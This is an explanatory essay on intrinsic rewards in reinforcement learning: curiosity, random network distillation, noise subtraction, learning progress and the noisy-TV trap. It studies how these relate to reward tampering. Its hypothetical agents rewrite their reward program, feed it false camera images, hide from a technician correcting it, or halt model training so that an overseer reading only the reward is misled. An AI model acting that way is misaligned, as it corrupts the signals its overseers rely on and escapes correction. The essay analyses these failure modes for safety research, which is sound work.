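# Telling useful exploration from reward tampering in learning agents

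## Exploration, intrinsic reward and reward tampering

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how things went. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it quickly. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

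An agent learns from the rewards it receives, so it learns little when rewards are rare. Designers usually give a task reward (also called extrinsic reward) for doing the intended job, and in many jobs this reward is zero for almost everything the agent could do. Suppose a job takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that picks at random will finish about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt scores zero, so the agent can't tell which attempts came closer. Taking a random action now and then, the simplest form of exploration, barely helps because the agent still has to complete the whole sequence by chance.

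So designers add a second reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or learning. This is intrinsic reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much the second term matters. Three versions of that term are common. Prediction error rewards the agent for observations that differ greatly from its world model's predictions. Learning progress rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, or in how compactly it can store what it has seen. Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works, measured as the divergence of its beliefs after an observation from its beliefs before it.

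Exploring for intrinsic reward does produce real learning. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated worlds under 24 different intrinsic rewards, without the task reward influencing where they went. They then tested how well the agents' models of the world supported specific tasks. On 25 tasks of controlling a simulated body, many of the agents matched others trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent working from images alone reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task reward. Curiosity rewards, which include prediction error and learning progress, did best overall. Many of the alternatives, such as rewards for visiting rarely seen situations, gave no benefit in Craftax.

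Animals also seem to treat information as a kind of reward. In *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) describe monkeys that could look at one of two cues before receiving juice. Only one cue showed how large the drink would be. The monkeys came to prefer that cue, and in a later experiment they gave up a little juice to see it.

### The coin and the book

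Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more observation can reduce it. For example, someone who does not know how a novel ends can find out by reading it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. Watching a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help anyone predict the next one. A coin from a stranger's pocket involves both kinds. Early tosses give evidence about whether it is fair, which reduces the epistemic uncertainty. Once that question is settled, only the aleatoric uncertainty about each toss remains.

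An intrinsic reward can be based on surprise or on information gain, and these can differ for the same observation. One standard measure of surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent had assigned to what it observed. Each toss of a coin known to be fair therefore scores 1 bit, including the millionth. The information gain from each toss is zero, because the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the coin. If a robot thinks its charging socket is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, finding the socket gives it 1 bit of information gain, and finding it again gives it none.

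*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some intrinsic rewards mix the two kinds of uncertainty, so they are not guaranteed to shrink as the agent learns about its surroundings. Even a small reward that never shrinks can draw the final policy away from the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 for cleaning an office, after which it switches off, and a weighted bonus of 0.1 per step for watching something random. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever gives a return of 10, so the best policy under the total reward is to leave the office dirty. If the bonus halved at every step, it would add up to less than 0.2, and the best policy would include cleaning the office.

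Oudeyer and colleagues give a good example of where learning progress should lead an agent. An infant learns little by predicting that a wall will stay put, because that is too easy. The colour of the next car to pass the window is new every time, but the infant can't learn to predict it. Predicting how its own hand will move when it sends a command to its arm is hard at first and then gets easier, so the infant makes progress there.

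### Four things a cleaning robot might do

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot as a recurring example. If the robot receives a task reward for each mess it removes, as counted by a program that reads its camera, plus an intrinsic reward for exploring, at least four different behaviours can earn it reward.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | Does it learn anything useful? | Is the reward mechanism intact? |
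|---|---|---|---|
| Useful exploration: seeking observations that bring usable knowledge | Opens a door it has never tried and finds a second kitchen | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulus-chasing: collecting intrinsic reward from observations that bring no useful knowledge | Parks in front of a fish tank, whose ripples it can never predict | No | Yes |
| Farming: repeating a cycle of real events because each repetition pays | Tips out a bin, sweeps up, and tips it out again | Hardly, after the first few rounds | Yes |
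| Reward tampering: changing how reward is produced | Rewrites the program that counts messes, or feeds it false pictures | Possibly a great deal | No |

The bin is close to a case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes makes extra work for itself. Farming does not require curiosity. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to repeatedly touch and release it instead of trying to win. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes an agent that drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up earns a reward. In all these cases the reward program works as its designer wrote it. The messes are real and the robot does remove them. The designer made a mistake in choosing what to reward, so Metoyer classifies farming as reward hacking, the broad name for exploiting a flawed reward.

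For one class of bonus there is a clean fix. Murphy reports a proof that a bonus cannot change which policy is best if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for situations, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant. If touching the ball raises Φ, then letting go lowers it again, and the loop earns nothing. Intrinsic rewards mostly fall outside this guarantee, since they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on where it now stands.

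These behaviours sometimes overlap. A robot that keeps tapping the glass to make the fish dart about is arguably both farming and stimulus-chasing. The distinction between the two matters little to an overseer, the person or system that checks what an agent is doing and can correct it, because both behaviours waste the robot's time and neither interferes with the reward mechanism.

### Two ways to tamper

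Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function is normally a computer program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. An agent can tamper with the program or with the information fed into it.

Reward function tampering means interfering with the program that computes the reward. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also include interfering with the human feedback that trains a reward function, and blocking a correction to that function. Input tampering means interfering with the information the program receives. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in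 its GPS receiver which makes it appear to have arrived, and so stops driving. The cleaning robot also tampers with its input when it tapes a picture of a spotless floor over its camera, because the mess-counting program still works correctly but is now counting mess in a photograph.

Input tampering can also hurt the agent, which may deter it. If the robot steers by the same camera that feeds the reward program, the picture blinds the robot too, and it may need to see to keep collecting reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors.

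They analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which show which quantities affect which. They point out that the robot also changes the input to its reward program when it turns its head, and nobody would call that tampering. The designer has some range of normal variation in mind, and tampering means going outside it. The usual mathematical description of an environment also doesn't mark any part of it as "the reward function", so someone has to specify which part that is and under what conditions it should operate. To tell whether the robot tampered, an overseer therefore needs to know what the designer intended, because a complete log of the robot's actions and their effects might not be enough.

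### Rats, wires and a loose word

Many writers call some or all forms of reward tampering "wireheading". The word came by way of science fiction, but the idea goes back to an experiment on rats, reported in Olds and Milner's (1954) *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account by the science-writing group NeuWrite West, the rats kept pressing a lever just to receive a brief pulse of current to a brain region called the septal area. The rate of reinforcement was comparable to that produced by natural rewards, and Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

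A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, reports that some rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, citing a 1956 article by Olds. This resembles reward tampering in a learning agent because the lever stimulated the rats' reward system without the eating through which food normally activates it.

Researchers in AI have stretched the word in several directions:

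- Everitt and colleagues mention it mainly as a name that some people give to tampering with the reward program or its output.
- Everitt and Hutter, in the earlier *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), used it for agents that subvert either evidence or reward.
- *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of idealised learning agents, applies it to an agent that takes direct control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. The demonstration includes a grid with one special tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10 to the power 16.
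- Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for manipulating the measurement process, and treat it as one kind of reward hacking.
- Metoyer uses it for an agent that resets the internal quantities its reward program reads. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues that is input tampering, so on the narrowest usage it would not count as wireheading.

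It is simplest to use "reward tampering" as the broad term for any change to how reward is produced, whether in the reward function or in its inputs. Wireheading is then the kind of reward tampering in which an agent acts on its own reward signal instead of earning the reward as intended. A robot that writes a high score into its own reward program is wireheading, and so is one that puts a picture over its camera. A robot that hides from a technician who has come to correct a faulty reward program is tampering, because it blocks the correction, but it isn't wireheading, because it still earns reward under the old rules.

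### Learning and earning

Much of the research on curiosity is about noise. The best-known example is the noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable observations that teach the agent nothing. A good intrinsic reward lets the agent lose interest and move on, which requires distinguishing learning from noise. An overseer worried about tampering must instead distinguish reward the agent earned by doing its task from reward it got by interfering with the reward process.

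There is no obvious reason for these two distinctions to coincide. The robot at the fish tank learns nothing, but it hasn't tampered with anything. Now suppose the robot starts reading the file that contains its own reward program. Its uncertainty about the file is epistemic, its predictions improve as it reads, and its beliefs about how the world works change a great deal. Prediction error, learning progress and information gain could all reward this. The last two are better at ignoring noise, but the file is not noise, so there is no reason to expect them to reward reading it less. Reading is not yet tampering, and a robot that understood its reward program might never change it, but it would need the same knowledge to tamper. If the robot then rewrites the program that computes its intrinsic reward, that reward no longer measures learning, and an overseer who relies on it would mistake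 the robot for a very successful explorer.

Existing work leaves much of this open. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that maximising an intrinsic reward may not yield the most informative experience available, even without tampering. Everitt and colleagues, who study tampering, leave the incentives that intrinsic objectives create to future work. Metoyer compares the two problems directly, using the noisy TV and a button that resets the agent's needs. Both are sources of intrinsic reward that the agent controls, and neither helps with the task. But the TV shows real images, which the reward program scores as it was written to, while the button changes the state that the program reads.

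## A television in a maze: rewarding prediction error

The noisy TV was a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, using only prediction error as the reward. The agents did better than one might expect. With one version of the reward, they scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In theory, random events should have trapped these agents, but Burda and colleagues did not see that happen in the games, so they designed a maze with a noisy TV to produce the effect.

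### The maze, with and without the television

The 3D maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a task reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. Burda and colleagues then added an intrinsic reward for prediction error, which they computed in two ways. With either version, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

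Next they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent still received intrinsic reward for whatever its world model failed to predict, and the new action always produced something unpredictable.

The television drastically slowed learning under both versions of the reward, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues present this as learning curves and do not report how many runs recovered. Most curves in the study average only three runs. The experiment shows that the television can trap agents, but it gives little evidence of how often they escape.

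In Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said that the agent escaped the television only when its surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on the screen. The prediction error available elsewhere had to exceed the error from changing the channel. An unexplored room can provide that larger error for a while. If the agent reaches the goal, the task reward gives it a reason to return, and that reward doesn't shrink with familiarity.

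### How the reward is computed

The method is much older than the maze. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes his first version of it, which works in four steps:

1. A world model takes the current observation and the agent's action, and predicts the next observation.
2. The agent acts, and the program measures how far the real observation falls from the prediction, for example by squaring the difference.
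3. The agent receives that mismatch as reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to seek more.
4. The world model trains on the new observation, so its predictions in similar situations improve and the reward there falls.

Schmidhuber used the word "boredom" for the effect of the last step. Once the model predicts a place well, the agent gets almost no reward for visiting it and does better by going somewhere it can't yet predict.

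Burda and colleagues used the same loop. They started from surprisal, the logarithmic measure of surprise that gives each toss of a fair coin 1 bit. If the model's uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal reduces to squared error, apart from constants:

reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

A world with a single pixel shows why the television keeps producing reward. Suppose that the reward is the squared prediction error, and that stepping forward in a corridor always turns the pixel to 1. The model starts by predicting 0.5, so the first step gives a reward of 0.25. If training halves the gap between the prediction and the pixel each time, the next two steps give 0.0625 and 0.0156, and the corridor's total reward never exceeds one third. Now suppose that the channel button sets the pixel to 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction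 is 0.5, so every press gives a reward of 0.25. Two presses give more reward than the corridor ever will, and a thousand presses give 250.

The general rule for surprisal is

average reward = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where p is the true probability distribution of the next observation and q is the model's. D is the divergence between them, which measures how wrong the model is, and learning can shrink it to zero. H is the entropy of p, which is the average surprise left over for someone who already knows p exactly. In the corridor H is zero, so a perfect model earns nothing. At the television H is large and stays large. As Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, point out, the reward settles at H even with infinite experience.

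Prediction error can be permanent even when its source isn't random. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for its subject, or missing information can each cause it. If a fixed program shuffles the television's channels, an observer who knew the program could predict every channel, but an agent that can't work it out will keep making errors, as it would with real noise.

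Better training does not remove the attraction either. Viteri and colleagues proved that, in a simple environment, an agent maximising surprisal will always choose a display whose randomness it already understands over an inspection from which it would learn something new.

Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw in a 1991 paper and proposed rewarding the change in prediction error over time instead of the error itself, which is the idea behind learning progress. But Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They and several later groups kept prediction error as the reward, which is easy to compute, and tried to remove the noise from it.

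### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues used the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will never predict the leaves accurately, so it will always earn reward for watching them, even though their motion doesn't affect it. The fix is to predict a short summary of the image instead. Ideally, the summary would keep only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another driver's car.

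To learn a summary like this, Pathak and colleagues trained a network on a different problem, called inverse dynamics: given the situations before and after an action, work out which action the agent took. One part of the network turns each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features. Another part guesses the action from the two lists:

guessed action = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

Here s and s′ are the images before and after the action. Leaves are no help in guessing whether the agent turned left, so training gives the network no incentive to encode them. A second model f, the forward model, then predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The agent's reward is the error of that prediction, scaled by a constant η:

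reward = (η/2) × ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

This removes noise unrelated to the agent's actions, such as the leaves or static on a screen that is always on, but not noise that the agent triggers. One of the two versions that Burda and colleagues tested in the maze used inverse-dynamics features, and the television slowed those agents too.

The way the features are learned suggests a reason. The method is designed to capture the visible effects of the agent's actions, and changing the channel has a visible effect. The network encodes each image separately before comparing the two, so it can detect a channel change only if each image's features contain some information about the picture on the screen. The next picture is random, so its features are partly random too, and the forward model can't predict them.

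Burda and colleagues warn that the features may also leave out important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect. A cleaning robot might need to know about a warning light on a machine, but the features may omit the light because it doesn't help show which way the robot just moved.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found this trap in an Atari game with no television added. In Bank Heist, the player drives around a maze robbing banks and avoiding the police. Driving off the edge of the screen leads to another maze and moves the banks to random positions. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features explored at first, then repeatedly drove in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because no model could predict where the banks would reappear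 or when the dynamite would explode.

### Random network distillation

Two months after the maze study, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a different repair. They stopped asking the agent's model what would happen next. Instead, they took a neural network f, gave it random weights and froze it. This target network turns any observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent has collected and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the predictor's error:

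reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target numbers are arbitrary, but the same observation always gives the same target, so the right answer doesn't depend on chance. The predictor's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it can be used to measure novelty. In a toy test, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor mostly on handwritten zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the lower its error on new examples of that digit.

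Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model too limited or too poorly informed for the problem, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is useful for exploration. Random network distillation (RND) is meant to remove the second and third. It depends on imperfect training, because an ideal method could make the predictor copy the target network on every input, and then even unseen places would earn no reward. The researchers found that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far.

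Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Earlier methods had found about half of the 24 rooms on its first level. RND agents consistently found more than half without any task reward, and the best agent often found 22 when the task reward was added.

The researchers let the intrinsic reward carry over from one game to the next, so that the agent would not become too cautious about dying. They did not do the same with the task reward, because the agent could then have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated the cycle forever.

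OpenAI called RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem" in its public announcement of the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, but later tests did not support this claim. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested methods on noisy Atari games, and RND was the only one that could not handle the noise in games with frequent rewards. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also trapped RND agents with noise that the agents triggered themselves.

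RND solves part of the problem. Consider a television that shuffles thirty fixed pictures. An agent rewarded for its error in predicting the next frame would earn reward from it forever, because the order is random. An RND agent's reward would soon fade, because its predictor would learn the target's output for all thirty pictures. But if the screen shows fresh static each time, every image is new. Jarrett and colleagues explain that when noise is spread over enough different observations, the predictor may never learn them well, and the agent can still get stuck.

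*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) helps explain what RND measures. It studies networks of infinite width, an idealised case that is easier to analyse, and shows that with a specially designed target network, the distribution of RND errors matches the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian calculation. The error can therefore be a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty, but that uncertainty is about a network's output for a given image. More data would reduce it for each new screen of static without teaching the agent anything about the maze.

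The method also ignores actions and their consequences. A robot that has often seen a lamp both on and off gets almost no reward for finding out which switch controls it.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues went back to predicting the next observation and had the network predict two things: the average next observation μ, and the variance of each of its elements around that average. The variance is an estimate of the noise. They then subtracted it from the squared error:

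reward = ‖s′ − μ‖² − w × (sum of the predicted variances)

The weight w controls how much of the estimated variance the program subtracts from the squared error. In the one-pixel world, the television produces a squared error of 0.25 per press. A pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal chance also has a variance of 0.25, so with w = 1 and a correct estimate the reward is zero. A new corridor still gives a reward at first, because the model predicts it badly and its variance estimate there is still low.

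No one tells the network which transitions are noisy. It learns that by minimising

loss = sum of (squared error ÷ predicted variance) + λ × sum of log(predicted variance)

where both sums run over the elements of the observation. Predicting a large variance makes the first term smaller, so it pays when errors are unavoidable. The second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The setting λ controls how readily the network expects noise. For pure noise, a little calculus shows that the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error divided by λ. The reward formula then subtracts w/λ times the noise. At a ratio of 1 the noise earns nothing on average. Below 1 some reward remains, and above 1 watching noise costs the agent reward unless the program sets negative rewards to zero.

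In principle, this handles noise whether or not the agent triggers it, because the predicted variance depends on the action as well as the situation. The network can learn that pressing the channel button, unlike moving forward, leads to unpredictable pictures.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits and had no agent. A 0 always led to the same image of a 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. When the network was trained on plain squared error, the rewards for the random pairs stayed much larger. With the variance subtracted, the rewards for the two kinds of pair eventually became equal.

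The second test was MiniGrid, a simple grid world of rooms and doors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues made one otherwise useless action fill about half of the agent's next observation with random values. In mazes of four and six rooms, agents using plain prediction error visited far fewer situations when this noise was available. RND agents explored well without the noise and badly with it. The agents with variance subtraction were almost unaffected.

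The third test used Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, with no task reward. An extra action replaced the next frame of the game with a random photograph, repeated to fill the screen. RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than variance subtraction without this action, but when it was available, both fell into the trap and variance subtraction did better. The researchers also tried random pixels in Mario, and again only variance subtraction avoided a collapse.

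They also checked how much the results depend on w and λ. The ratio in the table follows from the calculation above, and the other numbers are theirs.

| Test and measure | w | λ | Share of noise subtracted (w/λ) | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new situations visited | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
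| | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| Mario, furthest distance | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |

In Mario, the results roughly match the formula. The agent that subtracted least went furthest without the television, and its progress fell the most when the television was added. This suggests that subtracting noise reduces how far an agent gets when there is no television, though the table has no margins of error and some of the smaller differences could be chance. In MiniGrid, a ratio of 1 should have been enough, but the agent found only 5 new situations. Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that the network tended not to predict noise there because MiniGrid observations are mostly empty. They lowered λ to correct for this, and set negative rewards to zero to compensate for overestimates.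 So the method worked, but it had to be tuned for each environment, with the television available for testing.

The oddest result was in Bank Heist, where some agents with variance subtraction avoided the noise but ignored the point of the game. They explored the maze extremely well because they had found that the police don't chase a player who robs no banks.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that an agent is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from its own ignorance. Variance estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, which an exploring agent is supposed to seek out.

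Jarrett and colleagues tried to explain the noise instead of measuring it. Someone who bets on a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which explains the loss. Their method learns a summary of the unpredictable part of each event and gives it to the model as an extra input. The agent earns reward only for what the model still gets wrong. To stop the summary from simply containing the answer, a second term penalises it for including anything the model could have predicted from the situation and the action.

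More recent results are less favourable to all three repairs. In one test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the agent could trigger random observations in a simple driving task. The share of situations it explored fell by 85.9% with inverse-dynamics features, 60.0% with variance subtraction and 38.5% with RND. RND may have done best because an observation in this task is only a position and a speed, so the predictor can learn the whole range of the noise.

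### Is watching the television tampering?

In the maze, it isn't. The reward program runs as written on accurate observations of the screen, so this is stimulus-chasing.

The objection to that answer is that the agent controls the source of its own reward. Burda and colleagues write that an agent which is the source of the randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress", which sounds like wireheading. But under Everitt and colleagues' test, an agent tampers with its input only when it goes outside the range of variation that the designer had in mind. Here the designers built the television and supplied the button, so pressing it is within that range. If the agent had instead used a bug in the graphics software to fill its view with static, it would be tampering with its input, even though the rewards could be identical.

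Some later versions of the noisy TV are much closer to the bug. In the Mario test, the extra action replaces the image the agent receives with a photograph while the game continues unseen, rather than turning on a screen within the game. This is very similar to the cleaning robot taping a picture over its camera. The main reason not to call it tampering is that the researchers added the action on purpose.

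Agents can also push their inputs outside the intended range by accident. Burda and colleagues had two agents play Pong against each other, rewarding them only for prediction error. Their rallies eventually became so long that the program running the game hit a limit, started cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents.

Variance subtraction offers some protection against input tampering because it removes the reward for filling a sensor with noise, but this protection depends on the false input being random. Suppose an agent could replace its camera feed with an endless supply of films it had never seen. A model that has learned enough can predict much of a film, so the agent's prediction errors would partly reflect ignorance, and variance subtraction would leave the reward for that part in place. RND would also reward the unfamiliar images. The agent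 might learn a good deal from the films but nothing about the room it was in.

Tampering with the reward function would be even harder to detect from the reward alone. All of these methods rely on a network that keeps training, because training lowers the reward for familiar places. None of the agents in these experiments could interfere with that training. If the maze had contained a button that stopped the training, an agent could have pressed it early on and then walked up and down the same corridor, earning the reward for an unexplored one each time. An overseer who looked only at the reward would think the agent kept finding new places.

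## Paying for improvement: learning progress

Random network distillation and variance subtraction still reward prediction error, but are designed to exclude noise from it. Schmidhuber's alternative rewards the decrease in the error. The agent therefore gets no reward for a place it already predicts well, where the error has no further to fall, or for a television, where the error stays large.

In the one-pixel corridor, the squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.0625 to 0.0156. Under the new rule, the agent's reward is each drop in error, 0.1875 and then 0.0469. These rewards can't total more than the initial error of 0.25, however long the agent keeps walking. At the television the error never falls, so the thousand presses that earned 250 under the prediction-error reward earn nothing under the new rule.

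Schmidhuber measured the fall with a second network, called a confidence module, which learned to predict the world model's error in each situation. After every step both networks trained on the result, and the agent's reward was the fall in the predicted error for that situation. He tried this in a simulated world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly by fixed rules and partly at random. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the random explorer spent much of its time in states with nothing to learn.

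An agent can measure its learning progress only after it has trained on an observation, but it can learn which kinds of unfamiliar places tend to lead to progress. Schmidhuber (2010) gives an example in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. Each red box in a world contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. Opening red boxes earns reward and opening blue ones doesn't, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to open the next red box, even though it has never seen what is inside.

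### Comparing like with like

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to choose its own activities, as an infant does. They pointed out that the obvious measure of progress, the recent drop in the robot's error, fails when the robot has more than one activity. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when gripping objects and 0.2 when tracking them with its eyes. Switching from gripping to tracking then looks like progress of 0.6, although the robot has learned nothing. A robot rewarded this way will seek out such switches instead of working at either activity.

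They also had doubts about the 1991 scheme. It compares the error just before and just after a single experience, so chance can swing the result. It also needs a model that learns slowly, because one that memorises each example at once would appear to make great progress on anything, including noise.

Their own system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within the same kind of situation:

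1. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did and what happened next.
2. When a group of experiences grows past a set size, the program splits it into two regions. It picks the split that makes the outcomes within each region most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. Progress in a region is the average error some 15 predictions ago minus the average error now. Each average covers about 25 predictions, which smooths out luck.
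5. The robot usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress lately, and sometimes acts at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy and tried to predict how far away the toy would be. The robot could also make sounds, whose pitch determined what the toy did. Sounds in one pitch range made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in the third made it stand still, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way.

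For the first 250 steps the robot made all kinds of sounds. Then it concentrated on the pitch that brought the toy to it, and once it had mastered that, it moved to the pitch that made the toy stand still. It rarely used the pitch that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the complicated relationship about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. But the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy pitch.

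In this system a rise in error counts as negative progress, which can steer the robot away from new things to learn. If someone rearranges the furniture in a familiar room, for example, the error there jumps and the reward drops. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of the change in error, regardless of direction, so that a jump in error would also attract the agent. But an agent could then earn reward by getting worse at predicting as well as by getting better, which makes progress easier to manufacture.

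### Two networks and a subtraction

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a practical way to compute learning progress for agents that see through a camera, called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). Its design is close to Schmidhuber's, with two networks:

- The dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a.
- The error model g looks at the same observation and action, and predicts how large the error of the previous version of f would have been.

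The error is the logarithm of the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. The reward is

reward = g(o, a) − error of the current f

If f has improved at this kind of step since its last update, its error is lower than g expects and the agent earns the difference. The program runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts and observes the result, and the program computes the current error of f.
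2. The program stores the observation, action and result in one memory for training f. It stores the observation, action and error in a second, short memory for training g.
3. The agent receives its task reward plus β times the progress reward, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. Until the second memory is full, the progress reward is zero.
4. After every N steps, the program updates both networks. The short memory holds only errors that f made before this update, so g always lags one version behind.

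Each press of the television's button gives a different error, because some pictures happen to be closer to the prediction than others. But g learns the button's average error, so the rewards for pressing it are slightly above or below zero and average out.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls. In the one-pixel corridor, each update cuts the squared error to a quarter and gives a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, whether the error started at 0.25 or at a thousandth of that. A place can therefore keep producing reward when the agent has almost mastered it. The reward stops only when the error stops falling, usually because of noise or the limits of the network.

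### Is it a measure of information gain?

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. This would mean that data with more information gain never earn less reward, but the theorem given to support the claim doesn't establish that.

It concerns an idealised reward. Let θ stand for one possible setting of the dynamics model, and MSE(θ) for that setting's average squared error on the data. The agent starts with some belief about which settings are likely, called the prior, and the data turn this into a new belief, called the posterior. The idealised reward is

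r = (average of log MSE(θ) under the prior) − log MSE(θ_D)

where θ_D is the setting that fits the data best. The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood of the data under θ is −c × log MSE(θ) plus a constant, with c positive. It then gives

r ≥ information gain ÷ c

It also shows that if the information gain is zero, so is the reward. The converse holds provided that the likelihood varies between settings and that settings with different errors have different likelihoods.

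Under the assumption, c × r equals the log-likelihood of the best setting minus the prior average of the log-likelihood. Information gain equals the posterior average of the log-likelihood minus the logarithm of the average likelihood under the prior. The log-likelihood of the best setting is at least as large as the posterior average, and the average of some logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. So c × r is at least as large as the information gain.

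A lower bound and a matching zero still leave room for the order to flip. Suppose there are only two possible models, c is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2:

| | Belief in the better model beforehand | How strongly the data favour it | Reward r | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 50% | 4 to 1 | 1 | 0.28 bits |
| Case B | 90% | about a million to 1 | 2 | 0.15 bits |

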